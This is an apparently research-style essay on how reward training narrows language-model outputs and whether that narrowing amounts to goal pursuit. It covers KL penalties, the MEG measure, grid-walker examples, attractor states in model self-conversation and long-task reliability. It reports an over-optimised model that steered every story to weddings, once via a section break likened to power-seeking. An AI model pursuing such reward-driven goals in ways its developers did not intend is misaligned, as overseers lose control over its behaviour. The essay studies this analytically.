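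Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove in a simplified setting that this average never falls, even once the model makes no mistakes. They tested the result on a small network that had to find routes through a random graph with 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, the network reached 100% accuracy on its training routes, and the variety of its answers kept falling until it gave only one route for each pair of points. Further training then made it worse at routes it hadn't trained on. Adding the KL penalty preserved variety but limited accuracy. Wang and colleagues note that Cui and colleagues had reported the same decline in variety in reasoning models.

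Many programs subtract the average reward before updating the model. In the example with A and B, that would stop the drift, because neither answer would be better than average. GRPO does this within each group of samples, so it stops updating on a prompt once every answer in the group is correct. As long as some answers are still wrong, the more common correct method keeps its advantage.

If A earns 1 and B earns 0.5, subtracting the average reward does not stop the model from concentrating on A. A is always above the average and B always below it, so every sample makes A more likely relative to B. The update does not specify how strongly the model should prefer A for a reward difference of 0.5. A KL penalty does limit that preference, but a small beta still allows it to become extreme.

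These mechanisms could explain why nearly every run settled on one number when GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a model equally for saying 1 or 2.

### When the network cannot represent the target

A network may also be unable to represent the varied optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and earns a reward of 1 if the last digit matches the first, as it does in nine of the 27 possible sequences. As beta approaches zero, the ideal model produces these nine in their original proportions, with an entropy of about 2.0 nats. But the model in the example chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first digit when it chooses the last.

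| Beta | Probability of 000 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 2.52 nats |
| 0.2 | 63% | 1.10 nats |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.22 nats |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 0.04 nats |

At a beta of 0.2, the model gives 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222. It can produce these by copying the previous digit, which satisfies the rule without any memory of the first digit. At smaller values of beta, it almost always writes 000.

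The mismatch between the model and its target, which Dymetman gives as the cause of this collapse, explains only part of it. To never break the rule, the model must let each middle digit determine the digits on both sides of it, so it can write at most three sequences. A model that covers three sequences earns the same reward as one that writes only 000, and it incurs a smaller penalty. The limited memory therefore explains the fall from nine sequences to three, but the further fall to one must come from the training procedure. Dymetman's own check supports this, because a model that could see both earlier digits, and could therefore represent the ideal distribution, also collapsed when beta was small. Starting the run from a solution for a larger beta greatly reduced the collapse.

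Dymetman suggests minimizing forward KL to the ideal distribution. In his example, this keeps the model's outputs varied, but training raises the share that follow the rule only from 35% to 39%. For a network this limited, variety and accuracy conflict. Large language models are much more capable, but he cites proofs that some simple checks define target distributions that no standard language model can match.

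### Raters who prefer familiar text

The reward itself may favor the most common outputs. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues with the idea that preference data contain a typicality bias, which means that people tend to rate familiar text more highly. The tilted distribution shows how much a slight bias could matter. Suppose raters add α ln p₀(x) to an output's true quality, so that text the reference model finds probable gets a small bonus. Among outputs of equal quality, the optimum is then

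p_β(x) ∝ p₀(x)^(1 + α/β)

If one phrasing starts out three times as probable as another and α is 0.1, then at the optimum it is 9 times as probable as the other when beta is 0.1, 27 times when beta is 0.05, and about 177,000 times when beta is 0.01. This narrowing is part of the training target, unlike drift between equal answers.

*I've Seen How This Goes* predicts on this basis that DPO should leave a model less varied than supervised fine-tuning alone. The drops in variety in Mistral 7B and Olmo 3 Instruct fit this prediction, but they don't test the explanation, because neither study changed the raters' preferences. Typicality bias also can't explain why models narrow on math problems, where a program checks the answer instead of a rater who prefers familiar text.

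### What is peculiar to reward training

Supervised fine-tuning on data from a few sources can make a model's answers nearly identical, and it was the larger cause of narrowing in Olmo 3, so narrow outputs alone do not show how a model was trained. The difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training also does not lie entirely in the loss. Wang and colleagues prove that with rewards of 0 and 1 and no penalty, the policy-gradient loss is the same as the supervised loss on the correct outputs the model has just produced.

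Likelihood training on a fixed dataset keeps reinforcing a rare method because the dataset contains it as often in the last pass as in the first. In reward training, the model generates its own training data, so a method that becomes less common also appears in fewer of the samples that could reinforce it. Once it stops appearing, only chance or a penalty can bring it back. Developers who repeatedly fine-tune a model on its own best outputs create the same loop without using reinforcement learning.

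How much this loop narrows a model varies by task. During reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 Instruct lost variety equal to 5% of the base model's on average, but 37% on GSM8K. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger loss to a reward that kept favoring the dominant correct strategy. On most of the other tasks, Olmo 3 Think became slightly more varied during the same stage.

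## What goal pursuit is, and why low randomness is not enough for it

The tuned Gemma model that nearly always picks 17 is about as predictable as a language model can be, but that is no reason to think it is trying to get to 17. Whether a narrow model pursues a goal depends on what it does when its usual behavior stops working.

### A fixed end and varying means

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compares iron filings near a magnet with Romeo on his way to Juliet. Both move in a straight line, and they differ only when something is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, but Romeo climbs a wall that blocks him. Similarly, air bubbles rising in water stay trapped under an upturned jar, but a frog that needs air swims back down and gets out around the rim. James describes the frog's behavior as "the fixed end, the varying means".

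The detour matters because it first takes the frog further from the air. Many physical systems return to the same state after a disturbance. A bubble rises again if someone pushes it down, and a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. But neither moves away from its end point to reach it.

James also describes an experiment on headless frogs. When physiologists put acid on a frog's right knee, the frog wiped it off with its right foot. James writes that such movements can be almost as regular as those of a jumping-jack, so their low randomness was not evidence of purpose. After the physiologists cut off the right foot, the frogs at first moved the stump uselessly, but many then wiped the knee with the left foot. Some writers took this switch as evidence of purpose, since a fixed mechanism would only have kept moving the stump. James does not say whether they were right about the headless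 frog, but he uses the choice of means to an end as his criterion of mind.

The criterion is useful even without reference to minds. A system pursues an end over a range of circumstances if it reliably reaches that end in all of them, even though no single sequence of actions would always work. The definition has to include the range because a system can pursue an end in some circumstances but not in others. A thermostat keeps a room at 70°F in both mild and freezing weather by running the heater for different lengths of time. But if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on and the room keeps getting colder.

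### When actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

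pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. The chance for going right also falls to 0.30 if experimenters either start putting the cheese mostly on the left (q = 0.1) or change the ice so that the mouse usually slips (p = 0.25). A mouse that is after the cheese will switch to going left once it has learned of the change, but a mouse that is only used to going right will not.

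In symbols, let m describe how actions lead to outcomes, and let π_m be the policy the system adopts once it has learned m. The first requirement is that

π_m ≠ π_m′

for some m and m′ that differ in what the actions bring about. This is not enough, because behavior can change for other reasons. The smell of cheese on the left might simply make the mouse turn left. So the second requirement is that the difference disappears when experimenters cut the actions off from their effects. If they put the mouse on a random square whatever it does, moving the cheese should no longer change which way it tries to go.

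Removing a similar link distinguishes ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

Developers usually freeze a policy when reinforcement learning ends, so it cannot adapt to a new environment. Kenton and colleagues therefore generally do not count it as an agent under this definition. They do count the training process, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Similarly, a thermostat counts as an agent only together with its designers.

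A language model is a less clear case. Its weights are also frozen, but its behavior depends on its context, so we can apply the test to the frozen model if the context reveals the change.

### How much a goal helps to predict behavior

The definition in *Discovering Agents* sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of degree instead. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than random guessing we can predict a system's behavior by attributing a goal to it.

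To get a prediction from a goal, they take a utility function U, which scores outcomes, and suppose that the system favors actions with a higher expected utility but is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision with action a in situation s, this gives

π_λ(a | s) ∝ exp(λ × E[U | a, s])

The number λ represents competence. At zero the actions are random, and at high values the system almost always takes the best one. This is the tilted distribution again, with a uniform reference model and λ in place of 1/β. If there are n possible actions, the measure is

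MEG_U(π) = max_λ E_π[log π_λ(a | s) − log(1/n)]

The measure is the score the supposed goal gets for predicting the actual policy π, at the level of competence where it predicts best, minus the score of a random guess. For several decisions, the measure is the sum of these differences.

In their version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally often on either side, and the mouse can see where it is. If a mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its behavior has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so its MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always goes left is just as predictable, but its MEG for cheese is zero, because supposing that it wants cheese doesn't help predict what it does.

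We can see the role of randomness by rearranging the formula:

MEG_U(π) = log n − H(π) − min_λ KL(π‖π_λ)

H(π) is the average entropy of the policy's actions in a given situation. The last term is a reverse KL from the policy to the closest policy predicted from the goal. Lower entropy raises the highest score a policy could get, but the last term can cancel the whole increase if the policy fits the goal badly. For the mouse that always goes left, the three terms are 0.69, 0 and 0.69.

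The score also depends heavily on which goals one considers. If the utility function may refer to the actions themselves, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For example, we can perfectly predict a model that always answers 17 by assuming its goal is to answer 17. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would not be very informative. A better candidate is an outcome that many different outputs could bring about, such as a program passing its tests.

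MEG is also limited to the circumstances in which someone has observed the policy. A false goal may predict behavior well in those circumstances because it happens to coincide with the true goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues could distinguish the false goal from the true one.

### Four walkers on a grid

Suppose a walker has to get from the bottom-left cell of a five-by-five grid to the top-right cell in eight steps, each either right or up. It can take four steps right and four steps up in any order, so there are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 possible paths. A walker that chooses uniformly among them always arrives, and its choice of path has an entropy of log₂ 70, or about 6.1 bits. A walker that takes the same zigzag path through the center every time also always arrives, but its choice of path has an entropy of zero.

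Now someone blocks the center cell, which 36 of the 70 paths cross. The table shows how often each of four walkers still arrives.

| | Goal-directed | Not goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated (0 bits on the open grid) | Takes the zigzag path, but plans a way around blocked cells: 100% | Replays the zigzag path from memory: 0% |
| Spread (6.1 bits on the open grid) | Picks at random among the shortest paths that are open: 100% | Picks at random from a memorized list of all 70 paths: 49% |

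Goal pursuit does not require concentration, because the walker at the bottom left has 6.1 bits of entropy and still gets around the block. Concentration is also not enough for goal pursuit, because the walker at the top right has no entropy and gets stuck. The destination stays fixed for both goal-directed walkers, whether or not the route varies.

On the open grid, the two walkers in each row produce the same paths with the same probabilities, so neither entropy nor any other statistic of their behavior there can distinguish them. MEG for the goal of arriving is also the same for both rows. If a walker tossed a coin at every step, 70 of the 256 possible sequences would lead to the destination, and all four walkers score log₂(256/70), or 1.87 bits. In the rearranged formula, the KL term subtracts 6.13 of the 8 available bits for the concentrated walkers, and entropy subtracts the same amount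 for the spread walkers.

The scores differ once the tests include the obstacle. If someone visibly blocks the center in half of the trials, both goal-directed walkers score 2.39 bits. The walker with the memorized list scores 1.01 bits, and the one with a single memorized path scores 0.33 bits.

Reward training on the open grid could produce any of the four, because all of them earn the full reward. With a small beta and a reference model that picks each move by coin toss, the optimal policy chooses evenly among the 70 paths, because paths with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. That result doesn't determine whether the trained walker would detect a blocked cell, which depends on things like whether its input includes the grid and whether its training included obstacles.

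In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave the model each grid as text, and it moved one step at a time toward a goal square. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grids or swapped the start and the goal, so it was not relying on a bias toward certain directions. When a locked door blocked the way, the model, like the frog, took a detour. It fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

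The model also sometimes picked up keys that did not help it reach the goal. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two paths were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time. The drop from 100% to 17% when the door was removed suggests that the model picked up the key mostly, but not entirely, as a means to the goal.

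Failure on such tests is harder to interpret than success. On larger grids with more walls, the model's moves became less accurate and more random. Arghal and colleagues point out that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal, so they also examined the model's internal activity and found a rough map of its own position and the goal's location.

### The model that always wrote about weddings

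In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano's time at OpenAI. Developers had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward model that scored positive sentiment. When they gave it openings from a fiction dataset, every story ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

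This looks like goal pursuit, because the model reached the same ending by routes that varied with the story. A measure like MEG would give it a high score. A uniform baseline is of little use for text because any fluent sentence is extremely improbable under it, but we can use the original model instead. If one in a thousand of the original model's stories reached a wedding party, a model that always reached one would score about ten bits.

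But a habit could produce the same score. Training may have made slightly more festive continuations more likely at every step. The story would then drift toward a wedding even if the model never chose a sentence to set up a later one.

The section break fits this explanation less well, because a break adds nothing cheerful by itself. janus compares it to power-seeking, since it frees the rest of the text from the old story's constraints, and predicts that breaks would be more common when the story has no short, plausible path to a wedding. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. Breaks are also common in fiction, and a model that tends to write about a wedding when it starts a new story would get to one after any ordinary break.

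A better test would make section breaks useless for reaching a wedding. Developers could show the model several examples in which the text stops at the first section break, then give it a story with no easy way to a wedding. If the model uses breaks to reach weddings, it should stop using them and try to reach one another way. If breaks are only a habit, it should use them about as often as before. Running the original model on the same prompts would show how much the examples alone change the use of breaks.

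Another intervention could show whether weddings were the goal or only a means to positive sentiment. Suppose the prompt says that every wedding in this town ends in a massacre. A model that pursues positive sentiment should choose another happy event, such as a birth or a homecoming. A model that still steers the story toward a wedding is either pursuing weddings for their own sake or following a habit.

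The training process behind this model was an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. If the reward model had given higher scores to text about funerals, training would have produced a model that wrote about them. We can't infer from this whether the finished model would adapt to anything.

### Models that talk to themselves

When two copies of a model talk to each other without a task, the conversation often settles into a recurring end state, which researchers call an attractor. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. Two copies of the model nearly always began to discuss consciousness, then moved on to effusive gratitude, and by 30 turns were usually exchanging spiritual phrases, emoji or silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave the model a specific task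 or role.

Other models have other end states. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics. Each model's final messages had a recognizable character that stayed largely the same across topics, assigned roles and random seeds. When they paired different models, the partners pulled each other toward their own end states, but Claude Haiku influenced its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence.

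In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found the bliss state in four of seven models from several companies, usually within the first half of a 60-message conversation. They suggest that it reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than the characteristics of a particular model. But the other three models mostly did not enter it under the same conditions, so the model must matter too.

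Habit offers a simple explanation for these states. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* proposes that Claude has a slight bias toward spiritual subjects, which is barely noticeable in a single reply but grows as the model builds on its own output. For example, if a theme takes up 2% of the first message and its share grows by a tenth with each reply, it takes up about 35% after 30 replies, although no single reply changes it much. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* describes a related drift, in which each turn refers more to the conversation itself and leaves less to disagree with. Statements such as "everything is one" are hard to contradict, so a conversation that reaches them tends to stay there.

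Several interventions help show whether the models pursue the spiritual phase as a goal or only fall into it out of habit. In one, Anthropic allowed the two copies of Claude to end the conversation at any time, and they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual phase. If they had been steering toward that phase, they would be expected to continue until they reached it. This is evidence against goal pursuit, but it is not conclusive, because the option to leave may itself have prompted them to wrap up.

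Two copies of GPT-5.2 in conversation tend to end up designing frameworks and procedures, whatever they start with. In the informal study *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, researchers tried to block this directly by telling the copies to talk like people and not to design systems, write code or build decision trees. But by turn 22, the copies were working through a branching procedure for choosing a ten-minute task.

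Janus thought similar persistence in text-davinci-002 looked like the behavior of a goal-directed agent. But something without a goal can also persist, as a bubble does when it comes back after someone pushes it down. With the same ban and an instruction to talk about climbing, GPT-5.2 stayed on climbing in all three runs, although it analyzed falls and footholds in great detail. A model trying to get back to designing systems could easily have steered the conversation toward something like a training plan.

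The same study followed Olmo 3 through its training. Late in supervised fine-tuning, two copies of the model repeated the same polite offer of help to each other word for word in every run, and neither ever acted on it. After DPO, the conversations covered programming tutorials and fantasy stories. Late in reinforcement learning, four of five runs ended in calm, meditative phrases. The most repetitive conversations thus came from a stage with no reward training.

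None of these experiments required a model to move away from its end state to reach it. To test this with Claude, researchers could have software end the conversation if a spiritual phrase appears in the first 20 turns, and let the model see this happen a few times. A model that pursues the spiritual exchange should avoid such phrases for 20 turns and then return to them. In a control version, the conversation would end at turn 20 no matter what either copy wrote. Avoiding the phrases would then not help the model reach the spiritual exchange, so if it avoided them just as carefully, its avoidance in the first version would not be evidence of a goal.

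## The argument that acting over many steps requires concentration

Low randomness is not enough for goal pursuit, but it could still be necessary. A mystery writer who plants a clue in chapter one relies on the detective finding it in chapter twenty. A writer with no idea what chapter twenty will contain has little reason to plant the clue. A model that carries out a long task one token at a time may face the same problem, and concentration may be what solves it. The argument runs as follows:

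1. Reaching a distant end takes steps that pay off only if suitable later steps follow.
2. To choose such steps, a model has to predict its own later behavior.
3. Likelihood training preserves the uncertainty of human text, so a model trained this way has trouble predicting what it will do later.
4. Reward training removes much of that uncertainty.
5. Reward training therefore supplies something that agency over many steps needs.

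Li, Shi and colleagues argue in *Predicting vs. Acting* that an agent may have to minimize its long-term uncertainty, whereas a model of text has to keep the uncertainty that real documents have. If so, a model of fixed capacity would have to give up some ability to predict text to gain the ability to act, and vice versa.

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, describes RLHF as training a kind of agent whose world is text. The agent learns to prefer certain trajectories and chooses words that steer the text onto them. When the KL penalty is small, he says, RLHF removes variation that would materially change the trajectory. His claim is narrower than the fourth premise because it allows variation that would not.

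### The evidence from Llama 2 and OLMo

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared the base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their RLHF versions. The RLHF models were worse at predicting the next token in nine collections of text, including conversations with chat assistants. They still did not catch up when the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection. Longer training might have closed the gap, but the lost ability was not trivial to recover.

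The RLHF models also ranked candidate words less well. On passages from stories, the largest base Llama 2 model ranked an average of 6.2 wrong words above the correct last word, and its RLHF version ranked 8.6.

On their own text, however, the RLHF models gave their most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models on either their own text or human text. On human text, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

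Li and colleagues then gave the models 80 short prompts and drew 100 samples for each. To make the comparison fair, they sampled only from the base models' more probable tokens, which gave both kinds of model a similar number of distinct word sequences. The RLHF model still repeated long passages more often. On average, its most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the samples for that prompt, and about a quarter of the samples shared a 25-token sequence.

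Li and colleagues lined up the samples with software that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. They looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that appear at the same point in at least 20% of the samples. When the prompt asked how Python differs from JavaScript, nearly all of the RLHF model's answers followed the same series of anchor spans, with varying text in between. Base models showed no such structure. Li and colleagues suggest that the spans serve as an implicit blueprint for a long answer.

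Finally, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal state, to predict tokens one to three positions beyond the next one. The probes were more accurate for the RLHF version of Llama 2 7B than for the base version.

Some of the difference in overlap may come from the prompts. A base model given only a question has little evidence of whether the text is a forum thread, a textbook or an exam paper, while a chat model nearly always answers. Giving the base model the opening of an answer would remove that uncertainty and make the comparison more informative.

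### Later studies of the same effects

Ari Holtzman, one of Li's coauthors, later worked with other colleagues to measure the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025, *LLM Probability Concentration*). It was two to five times lower in chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 than in their base versions. At the start of an answer, it sometimes fell from about 12 to 1.2.

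In these results, supervised fine-tuning also lowered the branching factor, sometimes by more than reward training did. In one public set of models, supervised fine-tuning lowered it for stories from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it only to 2.17. In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect at 7 billion parameters and DPO at 13 billion. The Llama 2 chat models had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and reward training, so the 2024 comparison could not separate their effects.

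Yang and colleagues narrowed a base model's output without training the model. Whenever the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave no next word a high probability, they used a word from a small chat model instead. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor then dropped quickly. If a few opening words are enough to narrow the output, the base model could already produce the predictable continuations.

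The loss of predictive ability also appears in newer models. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict people's responses in psychology experiments, using data from more than 208,000 participants. Post-training made Qwen, Llama and Olmo models worse at this, by 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Lower randomness cannot be the only reason, because the models' top guesses also became less accurate, and lower randomness alone would have left those guesses unchanged.

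But further training does not always have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on part of the same data, became better at predicting people's behavior, even in experiments it had not seen. The effect depends more on what a model learns to do after pretraining than on the additional training itself.

### How small deviations add up

Rare mistakes matter more in longer tasks. If a model leaves its plan with probability d at each step and never returns, the share of trajectories still on the plan after t steps is (1 − d)ᵗ.

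| Chance of leaving the plan per step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost none |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the length of the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate s. If each step is correct with probability p, the length is about ln s / ln p. At a 50% success rate, this is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 steps for p = 0.999. A small gain in per-step reliability therefore makes much longer tasks possible.

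The same arithmetic affects which plan is worth starting. In the card game that Douglas and colleagues studied, three diamonds always win, and starting with a heart wins half the time. If each of the player's two later cards is a diamond with probability r, starting with a diamond wins with probability r². This beats starting with a heart only if r is above 0.71. If the plan needed 100 later diamonds, r would have to be above 0.993. An unreliable player should therefore start with a heart, so randomness in later steps can make an ambitious plan a bad choice.

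This supports the first two premises for plans that one mistake can ruin, but many goals can be reached despite mistakes. Someone tidying a room, for example, makes progress with every object they put away, whatever they do next.

### Deviations that a model can correct

Sinha and colleagues state that their formula assumes each step is equally reliable and the model never corrects a mistake. The second assumption excludes the behavior that defines goal pursuit, such as the frog's detour around the rim of the jar.

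Suppose a model goes off course with probability d at each step and, once off course, returns with probability c at each step. Over many steps, its chance of being on course approaches c/(c + d). With d = 1% and c = 10%, that chance is 91% after both 100 and 1,000 steps. A model that deviates ten times less often but never corrects itself has a 90% chance of still being on course after 100 steps, but only a 37% chance after 1,000. For long tasks, the ability to recover can therefore matter more than a large reduction in randomness.

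A defender of the argument can reply that some mistakes are permanent. An agent cannot unsend an email and may be unable to restore a deleted file. If a tenth of the deviations in this example are permanent, they occur at a rate of 0.1% per step, and at most 37% of trajectories will stay on course for 1,000 steps, however well the agent corrects its other mistakes. This reply succeeds, but it shows only that a model must be reliable at the steps it cannot undo, and the model can remain as random as before at all other steps.

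To correct a mistake, a model must also avoid treating it as a pattern to continue. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task in which a model looks up a number for each word it receives and keeps a running total. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best one made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier turns, the models, including the larger ones, became less accurate at turn 100.

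Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not become less accurate after their own mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have directed the models toward success instead of the most likely continuation. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the text. The second explanation has some independent support, since removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason. Neither explanation requires the model's outputs to be less varied.

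Concentration may even make correction harder, because a model whose next step barely changes when its plan fails is poorly placed to find another plan. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave models a partly completed plan, then told them that something had invalidated it. The branching factor was higher after this message than after a message that all was well, but the difference was smaller in the models with the heaviest chat training. Random noise also raised the branching factor, so the increase is not evidence that the models were replanning.

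### Predicting the end without predicting the route

A goal-directed system can be sure of where it will end up without knowing how it will get there. The walker that picks at random among the 70 shortest paths always arrives, but it can hardly predict its route beforehand. Its chance of crossing the center cell, for example, is 51%.

A plan for a detective novel needs later steps that respond to earlier ones, but the whole book doesn't have to be predictable before chapter one. The best reply is that some steps rely on particular means. For example, the clue in chapter one may be a muddy boot, which is of no use if the detective later looks only for fingerprints. But the boot is already in the text when the model writes chapter twenty, so the model can take it into account.

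The card game shows that predictable later steps are also not enough. The model that Douglas and colleagues asked for winning play would always have followed a first diamond with two more. It still usually started with a heart, because its first move did not take account of its own later moves.

Douglas and colleagues found some evidence of the same problem in tic-tac-toe. They trained a small network on every possible game, then asked it for winning play against a random opponent. When the network moved first, it scored 0.71 on average (counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5), and two rounds of retraining on its own games raised this to 0.83. However, their measure of the mismatch between predicted and actual play fell from 4.5 to 4.0, then rose to 4.6, so the higher score could have come from ordinary practice. This doesn't refute the theory, which guarantees that the mismatch disappears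 only in the limit.

The second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that an agent's early choices must fit what it will actually do later. This fit can come from training the agent on the results of its own actions, but not from low randomness alone.

### Which uncertainty likelihood training preserves

Human text is hard to predict partly because people have different aims. A likelihood-trained model need not keep this uncertainty to the end of a trajectory, because its own first steps can commit it to one writer's aim. Yang and colleagues found that base models usually become more predictable as they write. This happened even after prompts of random characters, so it isn't evidence of planning.

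The third premise is stronger when it concerns mistakes. A model that matches its writers perfectly also copies their lapses. If they stray from their plans at 1% of steps, so does the model. It could in principle copy their corrections too, but published text usually shows only the corrected version. And because likelihood training always has the model continue real text, the model gets no practice at recovering from its own errors. Reward training provides that practice, and this is a better reason than the loss of variety to expect it to help with long tasks.

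However, an agent does need uncertainty about the world. A model that is unsure where a file is should look before it deletes anything. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that base models gave wrong answers with high confidence to at most 0.5% of 22,267 factual questions, and that instruction tuning made such errors more common. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.017 to 0.264. Losing uncertainty in this way makes a model more predictable but worse at judging when to check.

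A model can also get better at acting without getting worse at prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for predicting how a computer would respond to commands. Its accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and it also became better at carrying out tasks, which *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes to the improved prediction.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested that explanation in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They rewarded some models for predicting the observation that actually followed an action, others for predicting an observation from a different moment, and a third group at random.

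| Reward for | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46% | 11% |
| The true next observation | 57% | 37% |
| A wrong observation | 27% | 35% |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 53% | 30% |

Success roughly tripled whether predictions got better or worse, partly because the share of steps on which the game could not carry out an action fell from 63% to between 14% and 20%. The trained models also got stuck in loops less often and compared more alternatives before acting. The models were predicting the game rather than their own steps, so the experiment doesn't test the second premise, but it is evidence against a fixed trade-off between predicting and acting.

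### Which randomness reward training removes

Steiner's version of the fourth premise fits the mathematics of the tilted distribution. For an unfinished text s, let V(s) be the average of exp(R/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish it. The tilted distribution then gives the next token a the probability

q(a | s) = p₀(a | s) × V(s, a) / V(s)

where V(s, a) is the same average once a is part of the text. If every possible next token leads to the same value of V, the ratio is one and the model keeps all of its original randomness at that step. Training changes a choice only if the choice affects the reward.

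A walker originally tosses a coin at each step to choose between right and up, and it earns a reward only if it reaches the top-right corner in eight steps. The table shows the optimum for a very small beta.

| Steps so far | Chance of going right, before training | After training | Entropy of the choice, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| Two right | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.92 bits |
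| Three right | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.72 bits |
| Four right | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |

The first step remains a coin toss because both directions leave the same chance of reaching the corner. After four steps to the right, a fifth would miss the corner, so the walker always goes up. Over the whole walk, training removes 1.9 of the 8 bits of entropy. Reliable success would require full concentration, with all 8 bits removed, only if a single path worked, as with a password.

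Steiner suggests treating the ratio as the agent's policy and the KL penalty as a budget that limits how far the policy can depart from the original model's choices. The walker uses none of this budget on its first step and most of it near the edges of the grid. Actual training often removes harmless variety too. For example, one network learned only one of many correct routes through a graph. That extra narrowing does not make the walker more likely to arrive.

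One critic objected that nothing here is specific to reinforcement learning. Pretraining also produces a policy, by copying the behavior of people on the internet, and fine-tuning on skilled behavior could produce an equally capable agent. Steiner answered that one can describe any system as an agent whose goal is to produce whatever it produces, but that doing so doesn't help predict its behavior. This is a reason for "agent" to mean more than "policy", but it doesn't show that only reward training can produce an agent, so the critic's point about skilled behavior stands.

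### Whether anchor spans are plans

Anchor spans are the most direct evidence that concentrated models think ahead, but they measure how much samples differ from one another. A hundred answers can share the same sentences because the prompt makes each one likely, even if the model chose none of them to prepare for a later one.

Li and colleagues can support the blueprint by pointing out that the spans come in a fixed order and that samples converge again after varied text, especially near the end. Separate stock phrases would not produce this pattern, but a memorized outline would, just as the walker that replays one path crosses the same cells every time. Researchers could tell an outline from a plan by inserting the point of a later anchor span into the first paragraph of an answer. A model with a plan to cover a set of points should then omit or shorten the later span, while a model with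 fixed wording would make the point twice.

The probes have a similar weakness. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that a probe could predict the future output of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though counting takes no planning. Li and colleagues themselves say that RLHF models' tokens are easier to predict because the text is more predictable. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used probes on a model's internal state at the end of a prompt to predict the length of the response, choices about characters in a story and the final answer to a question. They call this planning, but Hanna and Ameisen disagree, because a model may not use information that a probe can find.

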